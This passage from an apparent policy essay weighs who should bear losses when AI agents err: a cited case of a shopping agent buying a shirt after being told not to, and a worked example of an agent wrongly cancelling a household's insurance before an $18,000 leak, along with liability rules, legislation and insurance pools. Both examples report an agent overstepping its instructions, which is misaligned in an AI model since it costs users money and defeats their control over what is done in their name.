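Better evidence would resolve some of these disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

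The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. But it would not expressly require records that connect the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service.

Signed payment mandates are meant to supply that connection. Suppose they work perfectly, and everyone agrees that the agent bought a shirt after the user said "do not buy." The shop still shipped the shirt in good faith, the bank made a valid payment, and the developer's terms make the user responsible for the agent's actions. Someone still has to decide who bears the loss. In the household's case, even a perfect record would not settle the dispute, because it would contain the same six words that caused it.

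A record can settle who pays if a rule attaches consequences to it. In October 2015, the US card networks introduced such a rule for chip cards. If a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop, the loss fell on whichever of the bank or the shop had not adopted the chip. A similar rule could make a shop pay if it ignored a signed mandate, and the developer pay if its agent broke one. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks government action is unlikely soon and suggests that the industry write private rules of this kind, covering developers as well as banks and shops.

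### The call for new legal infrastructure

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubt that the market will fix this on its own. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their 2026 paper. Online shopping became dependable because businesses built legal and operational structures around it, which assumed that a human would consent to the deal and answer for it. McCormack and Hoffman expect that without equivalent structures for agents, courts will stretch old doctrines case by case, with costly and unpredictable results. They want the companies building agentic commerce, and the institutions that support it, to design these structures first.

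An interview summarised by the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor covers errors that agents repeat across thousands or even millions of transactions, which could lead to class actions. It also covers how hard it may be to prove what an agent agreed to, and payments that nobody can reverse. A court can order a refund of an irreversible payment only if it can find someone to pay it, so the parties would do well to agree beforehand on a forum for disputes.

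The Association has also published a white paper on a Legal Context Protocol in the same series. The Association makes its money from arbitration, so its interest in private dispute resolution is unsurprising, and consumers have reason to be wary given their experience with arbitration clauses. Its argument about timing is still good, because a shared record and an agreed forum are easier to build into a system before it has millions of users. They would make a rule on losses easier to apply, but the parties would still have to choose the rule.

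### The $18,000 leak under four rules

The table shows how four possible rules would divide the cost of the leak. It assumes the cancellation took effect, so the insurer owes nothing. The 70–30 split and the $500 excess are invented.

| Rule | Household pays | Developer pays | Pool pays | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | $18,000 | $0 | $0 | Users withhold access; developers have little financial reason to add checks |
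| Developer pays | $0 | $18,000 | $0 | Developers test and restrict agents; users may get careless |
| Shared fault, 70–30 | $5,400 | $12,600 | $0 | Both sides take care and keep evidence |
| Insurance pool | $500 | $0 | $17,500 | Depends on how the pool sets contributions |

To see the effect on a developer's decisions, suppose it has a million household customers. Each year, its agents wrongly cancel insurance for one in 1,000 households, and 2 percent of those households suffer an $18,000 loss before they notice. That makes 20 losses, or $360,000 a year. A check that prevents 90 percent of these losses would cost $50,000 a year. These figures are also invented.

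If users bear the loss and the developer's terms cap its liability at $240 per household, the developer owes at most $4,800 a year. Adding the check would lose it money, so it would have no financial reason to add it unless it feared for its reputation. If the developer pays in full, the check saves it $324,000 a year. When users bear the loss, households could protect themselves by withholding access to their insurance accounts, but only if they had thought of the danger.

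If the developer must pay for the whole loss, a household may give the agent access to every account and ask for 15 percent next time. The developer may also add approval prompts so that it can blame the user for clicking yes. Since users approve nearly everything, a prompt should count in the developer's favor only if it stated the consequence plainly.

Sharing the loss by fault looks fairest, because the household set a target that safe savings could not reach. But legal fees could easily use up much of the $12,600. Sharing by fault also works badly for an act that nobody could have foreseen, because if neither side was careless, neither has to compensate the other, and the loss stays with the household.

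Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. A developer could therefore argue that nobody would have expected the cancellation, but that argument would be weak if the developer's own tests had shown the same mistake.

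The EU's new product liability directive goes further, because it covers software and does not require proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it probably would not compensate for this loss, because it applies to damage that a defective product causes to property. Here the pipe damaged the house, and the agent only removed the insurance cover.

An insurance pool could pay within weeks without anyone having to decide whether the agent had permission. On the invented figures, it would cost each household about 36 cents a year plus running costs. If every developer contributed the same amount, a careless one would save nothing by improving, so contributions should rise with a developer's record of losses. One bad update could strain the pool. If it cancelled the insurance of 5 percent of the million households, and 2 percent of those households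 suffered a loss, as before, the claims would come to $18 million, or 50 times the usual year.

### Would developer liability make agents dearer or less useful?

Developers can object that if they have to pay for such losses, they will raise prices or stop their agents from doing anything risky. Some of that would certainly happen. The card networks fund their protections with fees on shops, and shoppers presumably pay part of those fees through higher prices.

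But users already pay for an agent's mistakes when nobody else does, through rare, large losses that don't appear in the subscription price. On the invented figures, full liability for wrongly cancelled insurance would cost the developer about 9 cents per household a year once it had added the check. Even if all its agents' other mistakes cost 100 times as much as the uncovered leaks, the bill would be about $36 a year on a $240 subscription. That is a noticeable increase, but a household facing an $18,000 repair would probably have preferred to pay it.

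Experience with payments also counts against the objection. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 limits on customers' liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. Bank of America is keeping agents out partly because nobody has settled who is liable, so uncertainty restricts agents too.

The objection is stronger for small developers, which one bad update could bankrupt, and for tasks where withholding an agent would also harm people. An agent that disputes medical bills may be most valuable to people who could never afford an adviser, and a developer worried about liability might withdraw it. A legislature could limit both problems by capping liability for each household at, say, $25,000 and requiring developers to insure against it. That cap would have covered the entire loss from the leak, and an insurer would want to see the developer's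 test results before setting a premium.
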